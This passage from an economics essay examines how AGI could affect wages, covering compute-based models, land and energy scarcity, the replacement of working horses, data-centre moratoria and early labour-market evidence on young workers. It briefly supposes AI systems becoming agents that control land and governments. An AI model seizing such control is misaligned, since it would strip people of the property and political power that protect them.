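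If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful and AI takes over each job as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Pay can then jump in either direction. When AI becomes able to do the last job that a group of workers can do, their pay has to fall, as the builders' did from 1 house to 0.75, because they lose the premium they earned for work no machine could do. Inequality could rise sharply during the transition, with high pay for people whose work AI cannot yet do and sudden losses for others.

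Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because jobs differ so much in how much compute they need and how hard they are to automate. They also think the transition could be slow. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This evidence is inconclusive, because the chip figures stop in 2013 and leave out the graphics chips used for AI, which the discussants say kept improving for longer, and the other analysis covers only vision. But if costs fell slowly, compute might stop growing before it was abundant, and the economy would never reach Restrepo's long-run results. They therefore urge economists to model how compute is produced,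 which Restrepo takes as given.

### Does AI's opportunity cost keep rising?

In the town, the value of one more unit of compute falls from 0.5 houses to 0.25 as compute grows. Restrepo proves more generally that once AI's abilities stop changing, adding compute either lowers the value of an extra unit or leaves it the same. This is because compute goes to the most valuable uses first and then to less valuable ones. Smith, by contrast, expected a richer society to keep raising the value of AI's best uses.

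However, the value never falls to zero. With enough compute, AI can reproduce the whole economy, so in the town another 4 units always make another house, which gives pay a floor. Smith is right that abundance alone does not make human work worthless, but in this model it also does not keep raising the value of AI's time.

The floor exists only if there is always another equally valuable use for compute. If the townspeople have all the houses they want, or run out of sites, an extra unit of compute is worth less than 0.25 houses, and pay falls too. Garicano's idle computers are the extreme case. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's production function turns work directly into people's welfare, so assuming constant returns means people never have enough of what AI makes. They object that people do become satiated, spend their money differently as they get richer, and value some goods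 because others lack them. Materials such as rare earths could also limit growth.

The opportunity cost of AI can rise when its abilities improve. When the town's AI learned to build, the value of an extra unit of compute rose from zero to 0.25 houses. This raised the income of the computers' owners, but the builders' pay fell.

Workers do better if AI also advances science. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets AI do research and multiplies the whole production formula by a level of technology that rises as compute grows. He does not discuss wages in this version, but his formula implies that they rise with technology, which multiplies the contribution of people as well as computers. Technology eventually grows at the rate of compute growth divided by *β*, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and *β* is 2, pay eventually grows by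 5% a year and output by 15%. The labour share still tends to zero, but the compute that would replace a worker becomes ever more valuable, as Smith expected. This result also assumes that no other resource runs short.

### Pay when AI changes how firms work

With constant returns to scale, the size of a firm makes no difference to pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) drops that assumption and separates skill at tasks from coordination, which determines how well a firm works as it grows. Its numerical example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others work together. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and anyone who stays out of work has the equivalent of 0.25. The results illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

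| AI's abilities | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators | Coders and writers employed | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Average human level at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Superhuman at tasks only | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Superhuman at coordination only | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | about 1 |
| Superhuman at both | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

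(A coordinator without a job counts as receiving 0.25.)

The wage rule resembles Restrepo's, since a firm that can replace people with machines pays each worker what it saves on machines by employing them. But that saving depends on the firm's size and who else works there. Coordinators earn more than coders and writers when the AI is superhuman only at tasks, because each coordinator makes many copies of the AI more productive. Firms no longer need coordinators if the AI is also superhuman at coordination.

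The pay of coders and writers falls by 94% between the first row and the last, which seems to contradict Restrepo's proof, but much of the difference comes from how the two models measure pay. Restrepo's model has one kind of output and measures pay in units of it. In the example of Imas and colleagues, the price of the firms' output also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.02. In the market where most coders and writers work, pay divided by the price of output is about 14 units in every row. They can therefore buy roughly as much of the firms' output as before, but far less of anything whose price has not fallen.

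The example also shows that people can lose their jobs suddenly without a dramatic advance in AI. This part of the example raises the value of staying out of work to 1. If the AI's coordination stays just below that of the human coordinators while its task skills improve from 3 to 3.3, mixed firms gradually reduce the number of coders and writers they employ from 4.6 to zero. If its task skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point firms run entirely by AI become cheaper than firms staffed by people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once, even though the AI would score no better on tests of individual tasks.

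## Competition between people and AI for land and energy

Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level fails if workers have to compete with AI for land and energy. People need land and energy for food and shelter, and AI needs them for data centres and power plants, so this competition affects the cost of living as well as wages.

Suppose a musician earns $50 a day. Food and housing cost her $30, of which $10 pays for the use of land. Data centres and solar farms then bid up land rents tenfold. If nothing else changes, her land costs rise to $100 a day and her total living costs to $120. Her employer still gains by hiring her, and she is still $50 a day better off working than not working, but she can't live on her pay. She can keep working only as long as savings, benefits or income from property cover the rest.

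### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), argues that wages are likely to end up this low. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y = A L^a K^b W^c*.

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. But investment can't produce more land, so *W* stays fixed. It can also stand for any other essential resource with a fixed supply. The wage is the marginal product of labour, as in Restrepo's model:

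*wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c*.

Because *a* is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage unless something else grows to compensate. Barnett counts AGI as labour because, by his definition, it can replace a person at any task, including tasks that don't exist yet, so running more copies has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

As a hypothetical example, let *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and suppose AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100. The table compares the results with the economy before AI.

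| What changes | Output | Wage | Rent per acre | Land an hour's pay can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 16 times | 16% | 16 times | 1% |
| 100 times the labour and capital | 63 times | 63% | 63 times | 1% |
| 100 times the labour and capital, and technology 1.6 times better | 100 times | 100% | 100 times | 1% |
| 100 times the labour, capital and land | 100 times | 100% | unchanged | 100% |

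If only labour grows, the wage falls to 100^−0.4, or about 16% of its old level. If capital grows as fast as labour, the wage falls to 100^−0.1, or about 63%, entirely because land is scarce. Technology then has to improve about 1.6-fold to restore the wage. In general, when labour and capital grow together, technology must improve about a tenth as fast to keep wages steady, because the exponent on land is 0.1. For example, if AI and capital grow by 20% a year, technology has to improve by a little under 2% a year.

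These wages are in units of output, but people also need land. The amount of land that an hour's pay can rent is

*wage / rent = (a/c) × (W/L)*.

Technology and capital do not affect this ratio, because they raise wages and rents in the same proportion. With 100 times the labour, an hour's pay rents a hundredth as much land as before, however much technology improves. When technology has improved 1.6-fold, the musician earns her old $50 again, but the land she depends on costs $1,000 a day. If her other costs stay at $20, she has $30 left for land, so she must feed and house herself on 3% of the land she used before. Better technology would help her only if it reduced the land she needs, as taller buildings and more productive farms would.

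### Short-run optimism and long-run pessimism

In the short run, Barnett worries more about capital than land. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project, slowed by permitting. If AI workers multiply much faster than the infrastructure they work with, wages could crash, as they do in the example when only labour grows.

He thinks other effects could outweigh this one for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. AI could raise both *K* and *A* by helping build infrastructure and doing research. He points to the Industrial Revolution, after which innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose well above subsistence.

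His long-run pessimism comes from the limits of technology. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so innovation must eventually slow. If AI and capital keep growing after that, the shortage of land and energy will push wages down, as the shortage of farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

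In those earlier economies, pay could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting labour shortage pushed pay back up. AGI would remove this floor. Pay could fall to the cost of running an AI worker, which may need less energy than a person for the same output.

Barnett guesses that there is a roughly one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He did not derive these estimates from the formula. The argument from physical limits doesn't imply a date either, because he believes technology is still far from those limits. But wages could start falling long before technology stops improving, if it improves too slowly to keep up with the growth of AI.

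His odds allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. They concern only wages. He is broadly optimistic about living standards, because people might live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity, although they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

The most questionable step in the argument is counting AI as labour. Economists normally count machines as capital, and in the example a hundredfold increase in capital alone raises the wage fourfold. If an AI system needs a person to direct it, more of it makes that person's time more valuable, as with other machines. An AI that can do the whole job, including the directing, competes with the person instead. Barnett's formula is therefore a poor guide to wages before AGI. It is a better one afterwards, unless people still have work that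 AI can't do or that buyers want a human to do.

The size of the effect also depends on the exponents. If *c* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.35, the wage falls to 79% of its original level when labour and capital grow a hundredfold, rather than 63%. The formula also assumes that firms can economise on land equally easily however scarce it becomes. If economising gets harder, wages will fall further.

### What happened to working horses

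The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing automation to the horses that engines replaced. Horses had long coexisted with new machines before then. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why demand for horses held up. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways eliminated some of the work horses did, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport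 quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine ended this growth. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, about 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a drop of 87% in 38 years (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture).

Horses still had a comparative advantage when tractors replaced them. In the LessWrong post's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means forgoing 5 ton-miles of hauling with the horse but 10 with the tractor, so the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. At an invented price of 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day, so a farmer who spends $1.50 a day on its upkeep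 is better off without it.

Comparative advantage helps to explain which jobs the remaining horses did, but not how many horses farmers kept. Csorba found that by 1956 farmers used horses mainly for light, occasional jobs such as planting, often on farms too small to justify a tractor. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year.

Tabarrok replied to the comparison by arguing that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for people. But early tractors were far from perfect substitutes. Farmers could plough with them but could not weed between rows of growing crops until a more versatile model appeared in 1924. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but neither animal. Manufacturers kept improving engines until they replaced horses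 anyway. So AI's being an imperfect substitute for people now is weak evidence that it will remain one.

Cheaper food did not stop the decline in the number of horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to feed. Smith argues that the scarce resources were urban land for stables and human time to look after the animals. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author also suggests that costs other than feed were decisive. Similarly, people could be unable to afford a place to live even as food and manufactured goods get cheaper.

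### How far the comparison holds

Leontief's own forecast was wrong. In 1982, when US unemployment was about to pass 10%, he worried that it was higher after each business cycle than after the one before. *Automation and job loss* (2016), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, notes that the rate has since been at or below 5.5% during several periods. This is good evidence against expecting mass unemployment from every new technology, but weaker evidence about AGI, because horses also stayed in use through several generations of machines that could do only part of their work.

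People also differ from horses in that nobody owns them and they can own land. A horse's owner kept what it earned and paid for its upkeep, and so had good reason to get rid of it once the upkeep cost more than it earned. People who own land gain as its price rises. In the example with 100 times the labour and capital, someone with an average share of the land would receive rent worth about ten times the old wage, but someone with no land would receive no rent.

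*Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes Leontief's remark that if horses could have joined a political party, they might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Unlike horses, people can vote to tax the owners of AI or restrict the resources it uses. But neither votes nor property would offer much protection if AI systems became agents that controlled land and governments themselves.

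Horses could not retrain as people can, although their owners moved many of them from coaches to local haulage. Retraining is valuable as long as there is work that machines can't do, but it offers much less protection against AGI, which could learn the new job too. If people fare better than horses did, it will probably be more because of their property and political power than their adaptability.

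### Limiting the land and energy that AI uses

Smith proposes using that political power to limit data centres. He regards energy as the main resource people and AI compete for. If more energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI might find it profitable to buy energy that people need to survive. He gives two precedents in which richer buyers far away outbid local people. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. In India in the late nineteenth century, growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. He expects governments to prevent anything similar with AI by limiting the resources it uses or taxing its owners.

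Barnett's formula can show what limiting AI's use of land might achieve. Suppose labour and capital have grown a hundredfold, and the government reserves half the land for people working without AI. With their old tools and half the old land, they would earn 0.5^0.1, or about 93%, of their old wage, compared with 63% if they had to compete with AI everywhere. An hour's pay would rent half as much land as before AI, instead of a hundredth as much without the reserve. The economy's total output would be only about 6% lower than without the reserve, because land has a small exponent in this example. Such a reserve would also give Restrepo's breakaway workers a place to work.

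The reserve's rules would have to cover more than where data centres are built. If landowners inside the reserve could sell solar power from their land to data centres outside, the price of land inside would rise too. Data centres would be using the reserve's land through the electricity they bought, just as distant consumers can use the Colorado River's water through the crops they buy.

A limit on AI's energy use would protect people's cost of living better than their wages. If chips became ten times more efficient, the same electricity could run ten times as many AI workers. People would still have affordable power but would face increasing competition for jobs. The doctor in Smith's example earned a good wage only when compute was expensive, and a fixed energy limit would not keep it expensive if efficiency kept improving. To protect her pay, lawmakers would have to keep tightening the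 limit or restrict compute directly.

### How far the competition has gone

Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. By the IEA's calculation, that is 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025 and about 3% in 2030. These figures include data centres that do not run AI. In November 2026, the IEA projected 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

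Data centres' share of electricity demand is growing. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that they used 17% more electricity that year, while total demand rose by 3%. But the supply of electricity is growing too. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That increase is more than four times what all data centres used in 2025. For now, electricity is more like capital than land in Barnett's formula, because investment can produce more of it.

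The strain is greater where data centres cluster. In the United States, they are on course to account for almost half the growth in electricity demand. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can supply at their peak, although the IEA does not expect all of them to be built.

A Cornell University study of four large US grids, described in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, found that data centres had raised wholesale power prices, most of all where grids were already stretched. The cost fell hardest on poorer rural households. Richer users are bidding up the price of something everyone needs, which is a mild form of what Smith fears.

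Shortages of advanced chip packaging and memory chips are also slowing the growth of data centres, and the IEA expects these shortages to last several years. These limits do not apply to people, so while they last, they support Smith's case that people will have well-paid jobs.

There is less direct competition for land. Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, covers 1,400 acres, or about two square miles, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A campus that size can change a town, but it is too small to affect food prices.

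American politicians have nevertheless begun to restrict construction:

| Place | Restriction |
|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order of July 2026 pausing environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | No new applications for 12 months from 15 September 2026 |
| Oregon | Governor's request in October 2026 that the environmental regulator pause permits |
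| Denton, Texas | 90-day pause on approvals |
| New Mexico | Governor-elect's pledge to pause large projects on her first day in office |

New York's order exempts projects that already have their permits (Engadget, *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*). Maine's legislature passed a pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. In Oregon, the governor's request that the state environmental regulator pause permits followed a ban on projects involving state land. DCD describes the request as a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

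These measures are much weaker than the limit Smith has in mind. Nearly all are temporary, and officials justify them by citing electricity bills, water use and strain on the grid, not wages. Some of the rules legislators want to write in the meantime would make data centres pay their own energy costs. That would protect other customers without limiting how much AI anyone can run. A developer who can't build in one state can also try another.

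Local governments also have a financial reason to allow data centres. Loudoun County has 245 built or under construction, and ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports that the county expects them to bring in $1.3 billion in 2027, about 40% of its revenue. A permanent limit would cost more for governments that depend more heavily on this money.

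## How work is divided between people and AI so far

Total employment has held up since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But employers have hired fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

If people and AI already divide work by comparative advantage, people should be leaving the tasks at which AI has improved most. The songwriter, for example, would switch to writing reports if the AI came to write more than 100 songs an hour while its output of reports stayed the same. Researchers can't observe such trade-offs across a whole economy, so they score each occupation's exposure, which is roughly the share of its tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up.

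### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left about 19% fewer young workers in the exposed groups than if their numbers had grown at the same rate as in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

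The young workforce shifted towards less exposed jobs. The two most exposed groups of jobs accounted for 57% of young workers in 2022, and these growth rates imply about 52% in 2026. But few workers seem to have moved from more exposed jobs to less exposed ones. The rate of switching between exposure groups hardly changed, and young people in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave them than before. Instead, employers hired fewer newcomers. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment at these ages fell by about 2%.

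Base pay has not adjusted in the same way. In Hendrickson's price theory, wages fall until people are worth hiring, but these employers have so far cut hiring instead.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, come closer to measuring relative advantage. They used language models to split about 19,000 work tasks into 99,000 smaller ones and rate how much time AI could save on each, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether people keep an advantage because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. If AI could save 60% of the time a task takes and finish 30% of the task alone, while people keep an advantage on 40%, the task's exposure is the average of 60, 30 and 60 (100 minus 40), or 50 out of 100.

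The paper then compares occupations in a US government household survey between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. For every 12 points by which an occupation's exposure to AI rose, the number of workers under 30 in it fell by about 8% relative to other occupations. The decline was mainly among young people without a degree, and in office and customer service work rather than programming. Total employment in the more exposed occupations did not fall significantly, and graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs there. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern.

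Work exposed to AI has been shifting from younger people to older ones more than people have been moving between kinds of work. That could still reflect comparative advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, and older workers have more of the latter. But a 23-year-old who can't get a first job has no quick way to gain that practical knowledge.

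### The remote-work explanation

Remote work could also have made employers less keen to hire beginners, because they are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, test this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that suit remote work are largely the ones AI can help with. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order, so a study can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

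When Lambert and Schindler consider remote work and AI separately, a two-standard-deviation difference in an occupation's exposure to either one predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the gap between construction carpenters and financial analysts. When they include both at once, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

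Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same remote-work measure to the payroll data and get a different result. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Shortfall in the most exposed group |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
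| Remote work | 15 points |
| Education | 9 points |
| Remote work, education and interest rates | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of this shortfall, and education explains about half. The final estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The effect of education is hard to interpret, because graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing what they learned at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In the household survey, Dominski and colleagues find that changes in remote work explain almost none of the decline among young workers. Also adjusting for how common remote work was in each occupation removes up to half of the decline.

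The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause of the fall in junior hiring. The economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. However, the gap in the payroll data widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. They also study whether junior or senior people fill new jobs, not how many young people have jobs. AI and remote work probably both contribute, but nobody has established how much each does.

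Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) covers graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education, in June, July and August, when many are looking for a first job. Their unemployment rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Counting people who want a job but have not been looking adds nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still find no significant rise in 2026.

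Both sets of findings can be true. Unemployment stays level if graduates who would have taken exposed jobs find other work, as comparative advantage predicts, or if they remain at university, since the study leaves out anyone still enrolled. A study of graduates would also miss most of the losses if these fell mainly on young people without degrees, as Dominski and colleagues find. None of these figures show whether the jobs young people found instead are as good as the ones they missed.

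### Handing work over and working jointly

Employment figures cannot show how people's tasks change within an occupation, but records of AI use give a partial view. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands a task over or works on it jointly with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues match these records to occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often users handed tasks over. This link weakens with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where joint work was more common.

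Remote work doesn't obviously explain why it should matter how people use AI, so this is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part. But the evidence covers one company's users, and Claude itself does the classifying. Joint use also has no consistent relationship with young people's employment in the later data.

Freelance clients buy single tasks rather than whole jobs, so demand for freelance work can shift faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. On one platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months. Translators could not retrain as machine-learning programmers as quickly as buyers moved towards work that AI had made more valuable.

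*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments tested much weaker systems than today's, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest.

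Human review can still make an AI's results less accurate. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects 6 of the 10 errors, and wrongly overrules 8 of the 90 correct diagnoses. Together they get 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that could be wrongly overruled.

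This doesn't contradict the theory of comparative advantage, which favors dividing tasks over having both parties do the same one. Radiology is closer to that division. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), there are now more than 500 approved AI imaging products, which flag urgent scans, measure organs or help draft reports. Radiologists still weigh the findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent they are and sign the report. As with the briefing Newman describes, splitting the job saves no time if explaining the patient's history to the AI takes as long as reading the scan.

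### Why the evidence does not test the strong claim

The strong claim about comparative advantage is that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. All the evidence so far comes from a period when AI was not better at everything and about half of American workers used it. Care workers and electricians have kept their jobs largely because no machine can do all of their work as well as they can. They have an absolute advantage in parts of it, so their employment doesn't show whether a comparative advantage alone would be enough to keep them employed.

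Good results now could also mislead. In the house-building town, anyone who looked at builders' pay before AI could build houses would have concluded that AI was good for builders, which was true only at that stage.

The fall in young people's employment doesn't refute the strong claim either. Smith's argument is consistent with people losing particular jobs, as long as they find other well-paid ones. A test would need an occupation in which AI is widely available and does every task better than people, and enough time for wages to settle. If people still earned a good living there, economists would also have to check that the reason was the opportunity cost of AI, and not a law reserving the work for humans or customers' preference for dealing with a person.

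### Checking what AI does

Forecasts about more capable AI therefore have to rest on theory. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to keep an advantage in deciding what machines should do, in checking the results and taking responsibility for them, and in work whose value comes from status or human connection. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying that the task was done properly falls much more slowly, because checking requires human time and experience of the physical world.

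People can check a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, which helps to explain why AI spread first to tasks like these. Checking months of work by an AI agent is much harder. As AI becomes able to do more than people have time to check, human checking will limit useful output. In Garicano's model, all the income goes to labour when human time is the bottleneck, so people who check AI's work could be well paid.

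Catalini and colleagues call the position unstable for several reasons. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. The payroll data fit this account but don't confirm it. Even if Lambert and Schindler are right that remote work is to blame, the supply of experts would shrink, because employers would still be training fewer beginners. Today's experts also help to train their replacements whenever they record their judgements in a form that AI can learn from. Catalini and colleagues also think that much of what people call intuition may turn out to be data processing that machines will eventually handle as well.

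Firms may also stop paying for checks that are still worthwhile. Suppose one in ten contracts drafted by AI contains a serious error. Each error costs $500, of which the firm bears $50 and its customers the rest. Checking a contract costs $40 and catches any error. An unchecked contract costs the firm and its customers $50 on average, so the check is worthwhile, but the firm bears only $5 of that and skips it. The need for human checking therefore doesn't guarantee paid work for the people who could do it. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear more of the damage. If this firm had to pay the full $500 for each error, it would hire someone to check the contracts.

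### Narayanan's case for gradual adaptation

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to have time to adjust. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he compares AI to electricity. Scientists discover a principle, companies develop products, and everyone else reorganises around them. These stages are separate, and an advance in the first does not immediately complete the others. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects jobs to change radically and considers AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

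The employment data support his view that adoption is slow. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the clearest change is in entry-level hiring. But the first part of his case assumes no break in the trend, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Slow adoption is also a poor guide to what people will earn once it is complete, since horses were eventually replaced even though decades passed between the first railways and the tractor.

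Narayanan says that people who expect AI to replace them may try to build wealth quickly, while those who expect it to amplify their abilities should build skills that complement it. He warns that anyone who chooses wealth and turns out to be wrong will have missed perhaps the best time in history to learn. But someone who spends those years on skills that AI then replaces may end up with neither a good wage nor a share in the machines.

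## Why richer people may buy more from other people

Anyone who follows Narayanan's advice to build skills that complement AI has to guess which skills buyers will still want from a person. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, tries to answer this by looking at what people buy as they get richer. He separates commodities, whose buyers don't care who made them, from the relational sector, where the value of a good or service depends partly on a human having provided it. The relational sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, tailoring and live performance. If AI makes commodities cheap, people's incomes will buy more, and Imas expects them to spend more of that income in the relational sector.

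Imas opens with Starbucks, which could have automated most of a barista's work years ago. The company tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive says that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats persuaded customers to stay. But seats and ceramic cups don't provide human contact, so the example is better evidence that customers like a pleasant cafe than that they pay for contact with people.

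### The income effect and Baumol's cost disease

Two mechanisms could shift spending towards the relational sector. One is the income effect, which needs no change in relative prices. Suppose a household spends its first 40 units of income on commodities and splits the rest equally between commodities and relational services. With an income of 100, it spends 30 on relational services, or 30%. With an income of 1,000, it spends 480, or 48%. Relational spending rises sixteenfold when income rises tenfold, so its income elasticity is above 1. But the share always stays below 50%, because the household spends only half of each extra unit on relational services.

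The other mechanism is Baumol's cost disease, in which services become more expensive because productivity rises elsewhere. Suppose a worker can make one chair or give one haircut in an hour, so a haircut costs as much as a chair. Better tools then let the worker make ten chairs an hour. Barbers will leave to make chairs unless a haircut pays as much as ten chairs, so haircuts become ten times as expensive relative to chairs, although barbers work exactly as before. If a customer buys ten of each regardless of price, the share of their spending that goes to haircuts rises from half to 91%. A customer who readily gives up haircuts for extra chairs could spend a smaller share on haircuts than before.

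People usually complain about the cost disease because it makes schools and hospitals expensive. Imas, following the writer Saffron Huang, sees it as an advantage because spending on expensive human services keeps people employed. He thinks the income effect matters more. In his view, the relational sector would grow even if automation advanced equally everywhere, as long as richer households wanted more of what it sells.

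He is right to rely mainly on the income effect, because AGI could weaken the cost disease. Barbers' pay rose in the example because they could have made chairs instead. If AI makes all the chairs, barbers lose that alternative and former chairmakers may start cutting hair. Barbers' pay then keeps up only if demand for haircuts grows fast enough to absorb the newcomers.

### How much income effects explain

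Imas supports his argument with an estimate that income effects account for over 75% of observed structural change, the movement of workers from farms to factories and then to services. The estimate comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), and it changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of the July 2019 version has the wording that Imas repeats, but that version's introduction applies the 75% only to changes in employment that the paper's model predicts. The figure is 73% in the June 2020 version, and the abstract of the published 2021 article uses only the phrase "the bulk".

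Comin and colleagues fitted a model of demand to data from 39 countries since the Second World War. The model predicts how many people work in agriculture or services for each person in manufacturing, given prices and incomes. They then calculated how much of the predicted change within countries each effect could account for on its own:

| | Agriculture relative to manufacturing | Services relative to manufacturing |
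|---|---|---|
| Income effects | 98% | 84% |
| Price effects | 2% | 27% |

The services column adds up to more than 100% because the two effects are not independent. The 73% is 100% minus the 27% for prices. It is a share of the variation the model explains, which is only 57% of the total variation in service employment relative to manufacturing.

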